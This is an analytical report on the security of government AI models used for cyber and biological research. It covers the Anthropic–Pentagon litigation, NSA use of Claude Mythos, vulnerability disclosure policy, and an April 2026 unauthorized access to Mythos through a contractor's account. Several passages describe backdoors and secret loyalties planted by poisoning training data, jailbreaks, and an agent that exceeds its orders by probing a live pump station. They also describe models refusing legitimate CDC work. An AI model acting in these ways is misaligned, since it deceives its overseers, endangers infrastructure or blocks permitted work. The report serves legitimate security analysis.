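# Security of government AI models used for biological and cyber weapons research

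## Why state agencies use general-purpose models for biological and cyber research, and what can go wrong

A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is an AI model trained for a wide range of tasks rather than for one scientific or military use. Government agencies, most visibly in the United States, now use such models to look for flaws in software and to study dangerous pathogens. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, CBS News reported. Those contracts cover much more than weapons research. Where the work does involve weapons, the agencies mostly call it defence, even though it consists largely of finding out how to attack.

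### Studying attacks in order to defend

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, and a few let an outsider read data or take over the machine. The developer can fix only the flaws it knows about, and a foreign intelligence service that finds one first may use it quietly for years. Governments and companies have therefore long employed red teams, authorised testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, so that the developer can fix them before anyone gets in. A model can do part of this work faster than human testers and across far more code.

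There is little doubt left that AI models can find and exploit software flaws. Meserole (2026) gave several examples in *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a US House subcommittee. Researchers at Berkeley used the models of spring 2025 to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep system found roughly 20 that summer. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting flaws. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI developers support, so he has reason to present their products as useful. But he also testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used agents, which are models that use tools to carry out many steps on their own, for everything from scouting a target to stealing its data.

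The same argument applies to studying pathogens. To decide which vaccines to stockpile, a ministry has to know whether a given virus spreads through the air, whether a changed strain would escape the existing vaccine, and how soon a hospital laboratory would notice it. Some of those answers come only from work that would also help an attacker. A leak can do more lasting harm here than in software, because a manufacturer can often fix a program within days or weeks, while a new vaccine takes months at best. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, lets states keep dangerous agents only in types and quantities justified for protective or other peaceful purposes.

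Dual-use research is work whose results can be used for defence or medicine but also for attack. The term applies equally to cyber research, because an agency that discovers a security flaw can either report it to the manufacturer or keep it for its own operations abroad.

One model serves both fields because developers train it on computer code, scientific papers, textbooks and ordinary prose together. This training produces a single set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A virologist and a programmer use the same weights, with different tools attached. Meserole noted that developers trained Mythos and GPT-5.5 for general work and that both turned out to be extraordinarily good at cyber tasks. Some models are specialised, such as GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology. But an agency that has already cleared a general model for its network has an obvious reason to use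 it for everything, and an agency that buys one to check code also gets its knowledge of virology, even if it doesn't need it.

### Three ways of holding a model

Where the model's weights are stored determines who can watch, alter or stop the work. An agency can send its questions to the developer's cloud service, use a copy in a government cloud (data centres the state has cleared for secret data), or install the weights on its own isolated machines.

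| Where the model runs | Who can see the queries | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cloud service | The agency and, unless contract or design prevents it, the developer | The developer, at any time | The developer; the agency can only stop using it |
| Government cloud cleared for secret data | The agency and the contractors who run the platform | The developer, by supplying a new version that the agency accepts | The agency and the cloud operator |
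| Weights on the agency's own isolated machines | The agency | The agency; the developer only through new versions | The agency |

When an agency uses the developer's cloud service, every question goes to the developer's computers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, was using this version in 2025.

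That ruling also gives an unusually full public account of a government cloud. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through partner companies. CBS News reported that the models reached classified networks through the data-analytics firm Palantir. The judge found that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers must test and approve. Anthropic had already told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

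Much of this rests on a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public sector, which is a weakness, but the government did not rebut it. A Pentagon official had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off mid-operation. He dropped that claim a week later, and the government focused instead on the danger of a poisoned new version.

New versions do give a developer a chance to change how a model behaves, and a different court gave this much more weight. On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld by two votes to one the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude as a supply-chain risk. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude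 Supply Label* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, quotes more of the opinion, in which the court said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version and that the Pentagon cannot work with systems that "remain trapped in amber".

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The California judge applied a statute about sabotage by an adversary and saw no sign of it. The appeals court applied a broader statute, under which motive does not matter. The courts largely agree on the technical facts, which are that Anthropic cannot control the copy already in use but decides what the next copy will be like. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the legal question remains open.

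The nearest public example of a model whose weights are on an agency's own machines is in New Mexico. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that the laboratory shares with researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The intended uses ranged from studying the ageing of plutonium to "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", but the announcement gave no further detail on the biology. Axios reported in *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) that OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy the model, so even a machine like this may depend on company staff to set it up. Los Alamos did not say in its announcement who keeps the record of queries or whether OpenAI may withdraw the model.

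In the pure form of this arrangement, the agency alone decides all of that. It can retrain the weights to remove refusals, and the developer's only recourse is the contract. The agency also becomes responsible for guarding the weights, because anyone who obtains a copy can run it without the developer's permission.

### Why agencies ask for fewer safeguards

Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. They rely mostly on the text of the request, and requests from defenders and attackers often look the same. An engineer judging whether a flaw is serious has to ask how someone could exploit it, and a public health scientist has to ask what makes a strain dangerous. The CDC ran into this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its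 partners to allow uses that fitted the CDC's mission. The California judge saw nothing in the record suggesting that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix.

Agencies ask for reduced-safeguard access, which lets vetted users run a model with some safeguards relaxed or removed. The Pentagon obtained much of this access. By January 2026, the usage policy for its platforms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted those two limits removed as well, and Anthropic's refusal led to the lawsuits.

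The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that steers its behaviour, monitoring that can intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov keeps some of this protection, but its monitoring only records a risk score for prompts and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read these scores, so they go unread unless someone in government reads them. The usage policy is a contract term that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means or check directly. The agency is therefore responsible for almost all access control, meaning the rules and mechanisms that determine who may use a model, for what, and what records are kept.

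This arrangement is defensible because agencies investigate their staff before granting clearances, which commercial providers do not do for their customers, and because analysts can hardly let a company's monitoring team see classified questions. But a clearance is based on a person's past, so it gives a supervisor little information about how that person is using the model now. The developer's staff also see attempts at misuse across a very large number of accounts, while an agency sees only those on its own.

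### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these categories to AI models. Confidentiality means keeping the model's weights, training data, users' questions and answers secret. For a state agency, the questions may be the most sensitive of these, since a list of the systems its analysts have asked about would show an enemy what they are investigating and what they fear.

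Integrity means that the system remains authentic and uncorrupted. Model integrity, more narrowly, means that a model has no secret or unauthorised changes that affect its behaviour. It covers the training data and computers as well as the weights, because a change to any of them can affect the model's answers. Availability means that the model works when its users need it.

Banerjee and Aarne think integrity has been neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. They say published security work has dealt with part of the confidentiality problem, and the market takes care of availability because developers lose money and customers during outages. The claim about availability seems too optimistic when the customer is a state. A government can order its own agencies to stop using a model, as the US government did in February 2026, and the developer's desire for revenue can't keep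 the model available to them.

The scheme can also miss an employee who uses a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, or an agent that does more than its user wanted, because neither has to steal, alter or interrupt anything. Anyone who checks a government model against only the three headings could therefore judge it secure and overlook both problems.

### Five failures

Five things can go wrong: an authorised user misuses the model, an outsider gains access to it, someone tampers with it, the agency loses access to it, or the model acts beyond its orders. A hypothetical case shows how these differ. An analyst with a security clearance checks the software that controls her country's water pumps. She uses an AI agent that runs in a government cloud and is set to refuse fewer cyber requests. The agent reads the code and lists the flaws, and she reports each one to the manufacturer for repair.

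An analyst who is short of money could ask an AI agent for software flaws, report nine of the ten it finds and sell the last. She would then be an insider, someone who uses authorised access, knowingly or not, to do harm. No safeguard in the model would stop her, because her request was part of her normal work. A colleague might catch her by comparing her reports with a log of the agent's findings that she cannot edit. An honest analyst could do the same damage unknowingly, by sharing the list of flaws with someone who poses as a consultant but works for a foreign intelligence service.

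Even if the user is honest, an intruder could get in with her password or through a contractor that services the cloud. The intruder would then have her past queries, which amount to a list of unrepaired flaws in the water system. The model would also help the intruder find more flaws, because the agency relaxed its refusals for anyone logged into that account. The agency can cancel the account once it notices the intrusion, but it has no comparable remedy if the intruder has copied the model's weights.

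Someone may tamper with the model a year before the analyst first logs on. One method is poisoning, which means placing chosen material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Poisoning could create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In this example, the agent reports flaws everywhere except in pumps from one supplier. Poisoning could also create a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests without the users' knowledge. In both cases, the analyst reads a clean report and believes it. Her agency tested the model before approving it, as the Pentagon does with each new Claude, but testing a model's answers will normally expose a backdoor only if the questions happen to include the trigger.

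Loss of supply needs less imagination. On Friday 27 February 2026 President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. The California ruling contains a long list of what followed. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its shared platform at once. The health department, to which the CDC belongs, moved to disable Claude and told staff on the Monday to work out what depended on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, told teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's models. (By April, according to press reports that the judge cited, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos all the same.)

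An analyst at one of those agencies would have returned after the weekend to half-checked code and a list of unconfirmed flaws. The same could happen if a developer went out of business or retired a version of its model. This would be less disruptive if the agency had the weights on its own machines, because it could keep running the old version, although that version would fall further behind the attackers' tools every month.

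The last failure can occur even when the analyst is honest, her account is secure, the model is untouched and the supply is steady. She tells the agent to confirm a suspected flaw, meaning on the test copy, but it finds a connection to a working pump station and confirms the flaw there. Meserole told the subcommittee that a model's behaviour is hard to predict but its environment can be firmly controlled, so an operator should permit only the actions a task requires. He said three capabilities are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The analyst's agent already has the first two, since it holds a secret list of flaws and reads code that strangers wrote. Under his rule it should have no outside connection, which would also keep it from reaching the pump station. The analyst would then have to fetch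 the manufacturer's manuals and send reports by hand. Meserole acknowledged this drawback, which an agency under pressure to find flaws quickly will face every day.

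## The National Security Agency and Claude Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government, which involves exploiting software flaws, and helps protect the government's classified networks, which involves removing them. It therefore had an obvious use for Claude Mythos when Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations in April 2026. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a security risk a month earlier. Court papers and public statements document most of the dispute between Anthropic and the government, but nearly all public information about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from anonymous sources.

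### The supply-chain-risk designation

The dispute was about contract terms. According to Anthropic's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described wider limits in a 20 November CNBC interview, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes. He said Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The California judge's description of the policy in force in January 2026 fits Anthropic's account better.

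Neither version has much to do with hacking. The January policy already allowed offensive cyber operations, so unless Mythos came with stricter terms, the NSA could have used it to attack foreign networks without violating either of the disputed limits.

After the talks failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth determined on 3 March 2026 that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts. This designation lets the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The government had previously used the label for foreign companies suspected of helping spies, according to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*. Hegseth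 relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A California judge blocked one designation within the month, while the other stayed in force.

### Project Glasswing and the NSA's use of Mythos

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reported that the project gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, early access to Mythos Preview, the first version of the model. The organisations were meant to fix their own software before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic at first publicly named only 12 participants.

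The NSA was one of the others, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, published that April. One source said other parts of the Pentagon were using the model too. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. Several outlets have since reported the NSA's use of Mythos from their own sources, and a senator has spoken about it on the record, so it is fairly well established. In May, Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment" and said the whole government was dealing with it, though he did not mention the NSA.

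The evidence that the agency used Mythos for offensive operations is much weaker. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed the claim second-hand on 5 June, along with the detail that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The claim is plausible, since breaking into foreign systems is part of the NSA's job. But "offensive" could mean that analysts looked for flaws in software that a foreign army uses, that they had the model write a working exploit, or that an agent took part in a live intrusion. These uses would need very different controls, and the public cannot tell which of them happened.

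Other agencies wanted the model as well. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos* that agencies were clamouring for new AI tools in June while the White House gave them no guidance. Three unnamed people told Reuters that by July the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, was scanning government code with Mythos. Two of them said the audits had already found many flaws, but Reuters could not establish how serious these were.

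### How capable the model is

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated network attack that takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a later version did so in six of ten in May. With so few attempts, the later version would come out this far ahead by luck roughly one time in five even if the two were equally good. Either result is still evidence that Mythos can sometimes complete a long attack on its own, but a simulation is a weaker guide to its chances against a network whose owners are monitoring and defending it.

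In June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a much more alarming claim. He said General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. The Economist cited the remark, and it spread quickly online. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that the magazine's defence editor then posted a correction. A US official had told him that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red-team exercise on the government's own networks.

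An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a similar account. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this official said only that the model had found weaknesses within hours, not that it had used them to get in. Senator Warner was repeating what someone else told him, while the official may know more but has an interest in calming people down. I would put more weight on the official's version because it explains how Warner could have come by his. In both accounts the model needed only hours, which is bad enough for networks that hold state secrets, but nothing in the official's account supports "almost all".

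### The June export-control directive

Anthropic released two newer models in June. Fable 5 was for the public and carried extra cyber safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to approved users. Within days Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both under export controls, as Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported. Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning that it had found a way round the safeguards. The government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. (The letter was a separate measure from the executive order on voluntary model testing that the president had issued earlier that month.)

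Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by cutting off every customer, including American ones. It called the affair a misunderstanding.

Two people who spoke anonymously to Defense One said the NSA was among those affected. One said some analysts had received notice on a Friday that they would lose Mythos. The other thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The official who corrected Warner's remark added that the red teams had also lost the model, because their authority to use it came through Glasswing.

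This was hard to reconcile with the government's stated aim. The official who spoke to Axios said that the models had to stay locked down until the national security apparatus was hardened, perhaps within weeks. Hardening a network means finding and repairing its flaws, and the red teams had been using Mythos to find them.

The government soon lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access across its own platforms and cloud services on 1 July (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The NSA's analysts could then return to Mythos 5, but this doesn't establish that they did.

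### Access and litigation in late 2026

In August the California judge, Rita Lin, permanently struck down one of the two designations. She found that the Pentagon had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic and had violated its right to free speech. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in September. Its majority attributed the designation to the failed negotiation and saw no connection with Anthropic's public statements. The majority also considered motive irrelevant, because it read the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required malice.

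The evidence before the appeals court was modest. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The court still accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if a model refused a request during a military operation.

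On 18 November, the government asked the full court not to rehear the case, arguing that it raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Petitions for rehearing usually fail. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

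While the litigation continued, the Pentagon fast-tracked a migration to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reported that the department had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He also excluded the uses that Anthropic refuses to permit. A defensive scan of the NSA's own networks could fall outside all of these categories, so his answer leaves open whether the agency still has Mythos.

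Access has widened for the rest of the government. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that approved public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified work, so it doesn't replace whatever the NSA was using on classified networks. Within about nine months, the government had excluded Anthropic from its defence supply chain, put its models under export controls, lifted those controls and given its civilian security teams a new way to buy the models.

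### Who controls the NSA's use

Before an NSA analyst can use Mythos, the US government must have legal authority for the operation, and Anthropic must have agreed to give the agency access to the model. If the official's account of the red teams is right, Anthropic gave that agreement through its early-access programme for tests on classified networks. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA has published the terms. The NSA also has not explained who approves a particular task, or whether an analyst with permission to scan American networks needs new approval before using the model on a foreign network.

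That second approval matters because the model may give no sign of the difference. Commercial customers have faced a milder form of this problem. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) reported that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, advises giving an agent at most the permissions of the employee it works for, and often fewer. At the NSA, even an employee's permissions may be too broad for an agent, since a senior analyst can have lawful access to many secrets that her current task doesn't require. A narrower rule would give the agent access to one named network, for one approved purpose, until a fixed date.

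The California judge found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov from its own offices, but the engineers reportedly working inside the agency might see them while working beside an analyst. How much these engineers can see or change depends on their clearances and duties, which are not public. An engineer who only teaches analysts how to phrase requests does not need to see real findings, but one who connects the model to the agency's tools would probably see which targets it examines and could change what it is allowed to do without changing its weights.

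Such people are useful there because they know how the model fails and might notice an odd pattern of use that an agency supervisor would miss. But each of them is also a possible insider threat, with knowledge of the model and of secret operations. Even without repeating a classified fact, they could bring back lessons that influence how Anthropic trains the next version. The D.C. Circuit judges worried about that kind of influence. An agency could reduce the risk by letting the engineers work only on test data, and by having its own staff approve and log every change they make.

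The president's February 2026 order and the Pentagon's designation were supposed to end the military's use of Anthropic, but the NSA reportedly began using Mythos anyway. A Commerce Department rule aimed at foreigners then interrupted that use, because Anthropic complied by shutting off access for everyone. Mythos 5 therefore cannot have run entirely under the agency's control in the way that Claude Gov does once the Pentagon has installed it. The agency could perhaps still use older versions, and these may have been under an arrangement more like Claude Gov's, but that is a guess.

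Anthropic cut off the NSA under a government order, and nobody has shown that it did so to impose its own policy, which weakens one of the Pentagon's arguments. But the cutoff strengthens another, because an agency that uses a model through a supplier's service can lose access within a day, whoever gives the order.

### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

The Pentagon argues that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that voters can remove the people who run it, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions to the law, officers would have to consult a contract before acting, and the model might refuse at a critical moment. The Pentagon also cannot know what a company will object to next year.

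The strongest argument for Anthropic's position is that, in intelligence work, the government's own lawyers often decide in secret what is "lawful". In the best-known example, the NSA spent years collecting the phone records of most Americans in bulk under a secret reading of a statute. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised it. An "all lawful purposes" clause would have allowed a model to analyse those records for as long as the secret reading held, whereas a supplier's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would have forbidden it from the start.

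It would have forbidden it, at least on paper. Anthropic would probably not have learned of a breach, so its remaining safeguards are the refusals it trains into a model, which can fail or misfire, and its freedom to withhold the next version. These are weak checks on misuse, and weaker still for offensive cyber operations, which the policy allowed. An NSA analyst who misused Mythos to break into a system would have violated the agency's rules and perhaps the law, but not necessarily any condition Anthropic had set.

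The limits are a poor veto because a company that can't see, change or stop a model in use can't overrule a commander, though it can refuse to supply him. Companies often refuse to sell on a customer's terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send its employees into a war zone without protection. I think this is a good objection to the designation, but it is weaker when only one supplier has what the state needs. The Pentagon could replace Claude for ordinary office work with a model from Google or OpenAI, but if Mythos was far ahead at finding flaws in the spring of 2026, a refusal to sell it would have come much closer to a veto.

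The case for letting a supplier limit how the agency uses its model depends a good deal on how many companies can supply an equivalent one. If several can, the limits do little to restrict the state or protect the public, because the agency can go to a competitor with fewer scruples. If only one can, the limits do constrain the agency, and it becomes harder to defend leaving them to a company's management. In either case, they do not replace an overseer outside the agency who can read the logs, and who could have caught an unlawful use under either side's contract.

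### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

An agency that keeps a flaw secret for spying leaves everyone who uses the product exposed, but reporting the flaw would protect the agency's targets too. The US government decides whether to report or keep a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current rules for that process in November 2017.

An agency that discovers a flaw not yet publicly known reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies with an interest, which have five working days to agree or object. If an agency objects and discussion doesn't settle the matter, the case goes to the Equities Review Board. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, but also from departments such as Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, which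 have more reason to want the flaw fixed. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence or police work. It normally meets once a month and can decide by majority vote. If it votes for disclosure, the government tells the manufacturer, usually within seven working days. If it votes to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

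There are exceptions. Agreements with foreign partners or companies, and especially sensitive operations, can keep a flaw away from the full board.

These rules suit a world in which skilled people find flaws slowly. In its first public count, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had withheld in earlier years. By comparison, Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws by late May 2026 in Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six outside firms had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed more than 90 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026). Some of the organisations in Anthropic's early-access programme later reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July.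 The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) noted in *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云* (2026) that the organisations had confirmed these flaws themselves and that no independent party had audited the total.

Most of these flaws will never come before the board, because private companies found them and can report them as they like, while the process covers only flaws the government finds or acquires. The NSA's total is secret, but the agency wouldn't need to find many to give the board, which meets monthly, more cases than it could discuss one at a time. One per cent of 129,000 is 1,290, about 33 times the number disclosed through the process in 2023. Flaws stay secret while they await a decision, so a backlog has the same effect on the public as a decision to keep them all secret.

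Mythos also weakens the main argument for keeping a flaw secret, which is that nobody else is likely to find it soon. In 2017, when people did the searching, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stockpile of such flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered fewer than 6 per cent of them within a year. By June 2026 about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos through Glasswing, and unauthorised users had reached the model as well. If the NSA finds a flaw by using Mythos to search a common program, any of these other users might soon find it too. The agency should therefore expect such flaws to lose their value sooner, and should worry more about who else is using them while it keeps them secret.

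A simple remedy would be to disclose nearly every flaw that a model finds, with a short list of exceptions that the board examines properly. The NSA would lose less than it once would have, since it could look for another flaw to replace any it disclosed. Manufacturers might like the policy less. Shivam reported in *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* that, of the more than 23,000 possible flaws in Anthropic's open-source scan, developers had fixed just 97 at the source by the May update. Many open-source projects depend on a handful of volunteers. Even a finished patch creates a danger for anyone who is slow to install it, because attackers can study the change and work out what was wrong. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, told TechTarget that a patch gives them "a complete blueprint".

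The government would therefore have to send the worst flaws first, attach a proposed repair where the model can write one, and pay for some of the checking. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, also argues that the coming flood of machine-found flaws requires changes to the process for deciding which ones to keep secret. Michael Daniel oversaw that process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and accepts that governments may sometimes keep a flaw. A revised process would also have to deal with the supplier. If Anthropic's engineers inside the NSA can see what Mythos finds there, employees of a private company know about flaws that the government has decided to keep secret. The 2017 rules predate such arrangements and give the board no particular guidance about them.

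## The April 2026 breach of Mythos access and the protection of model weights

Anthropic planned to limit Claude Mythos to organisations it had chosen. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of other people began using the model on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced that plan. They used a contractor's access, and there is no sign that they copied the model's weights. An agency that holds such a model has to guard against both unauthorised use and theft of the weights, which require largely different defences.

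### What happened in April

The group met in a private Discord channel, where members looked for information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access to Anthropic's services through that job, but the group still had to work out where Mythos was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group guessed the location using knowledge of Anthropic's earlier practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

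Bloomberg had good evidence for its central claim, because the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The rest of its account depends mostly on one unnamed person. That person seems to be the contractor's worker, judging by the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, and would have good reason to make the affair sound harmless. The many outlets that repeated the story took it from Bloomberg, so their reports add little evidence.

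The source said that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. The group had used it for tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the group kept to such tasks to avoid Anthropic's notice. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, so the access lasted at least two weeks.

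Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems, but the investigation was still under way and had not ruled out either possibility. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, while the company's statement referred only to Mythos Preview.

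It remains unknown which contractor was involved, exactly how many people used the model, whether Anthropic's monitoring had noticed them before journalists contacted the company, when the company cut off their access, and what its investigation found. About a week after the story broke, The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* still described the details as unclear.

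### Stolen access and stolen weights

The Discord group used Mythos much as a customer would, sending questions to computers that someone else ran and receiving answers without obtaining the weights. The operator of such a service can log each request, limit how many a user makes, and cancel the account. Anthropic can also withdraw one version and leave another running. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when the June export order made Anthropic shut down Mythos 5, some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, kept the preview version. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

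Cancelling an account doesn't erase what the intruder has already learned. If the Discord group had spent its two weeks looking for flaws in hospital software, it would have kept its list of flaws after losing access. Complete logs are worth keeping even when they fail to prevent a breach, because the operator could at least use them to identify those flaws and warn the hospitals.

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer cannot cut off their access by cancelling an account. The thief can run the model on their own computers without keeping logs, retrain it to remove its refusals and give copies to others. Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND (2024) cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) to run a stolen model. The thief would also need suitable computers and the model's architecture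 (the arrangement of its parts), which they might be able to infer from the weights.

A developer cannot take back model weights once they leak. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted a copy on a public forum. The leaked copy lost value as newer models overtook it, and a stolen copy of Mythos would too. But an attacker needs only a few months with a model that finds unknown flaws to do a great deal of damage.

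After the April breach, David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online forum had got hold of Mythos, China must have done so already. A state could plausibly do what a group of hobbyists did, but Lindner offered no evidence that one had. Even if a state had used a contractor's account to reach Mythos, that would not have given it the model's weights.

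### Why each partner adds a way in

Lindner's stronger argument was that a leak was nearly inevitable. Anthropic had limited Mythos to a few dozen companies, but he thought thousands of people inside them probably had access, and an intruder needs only one of them to be careless or dishonest.

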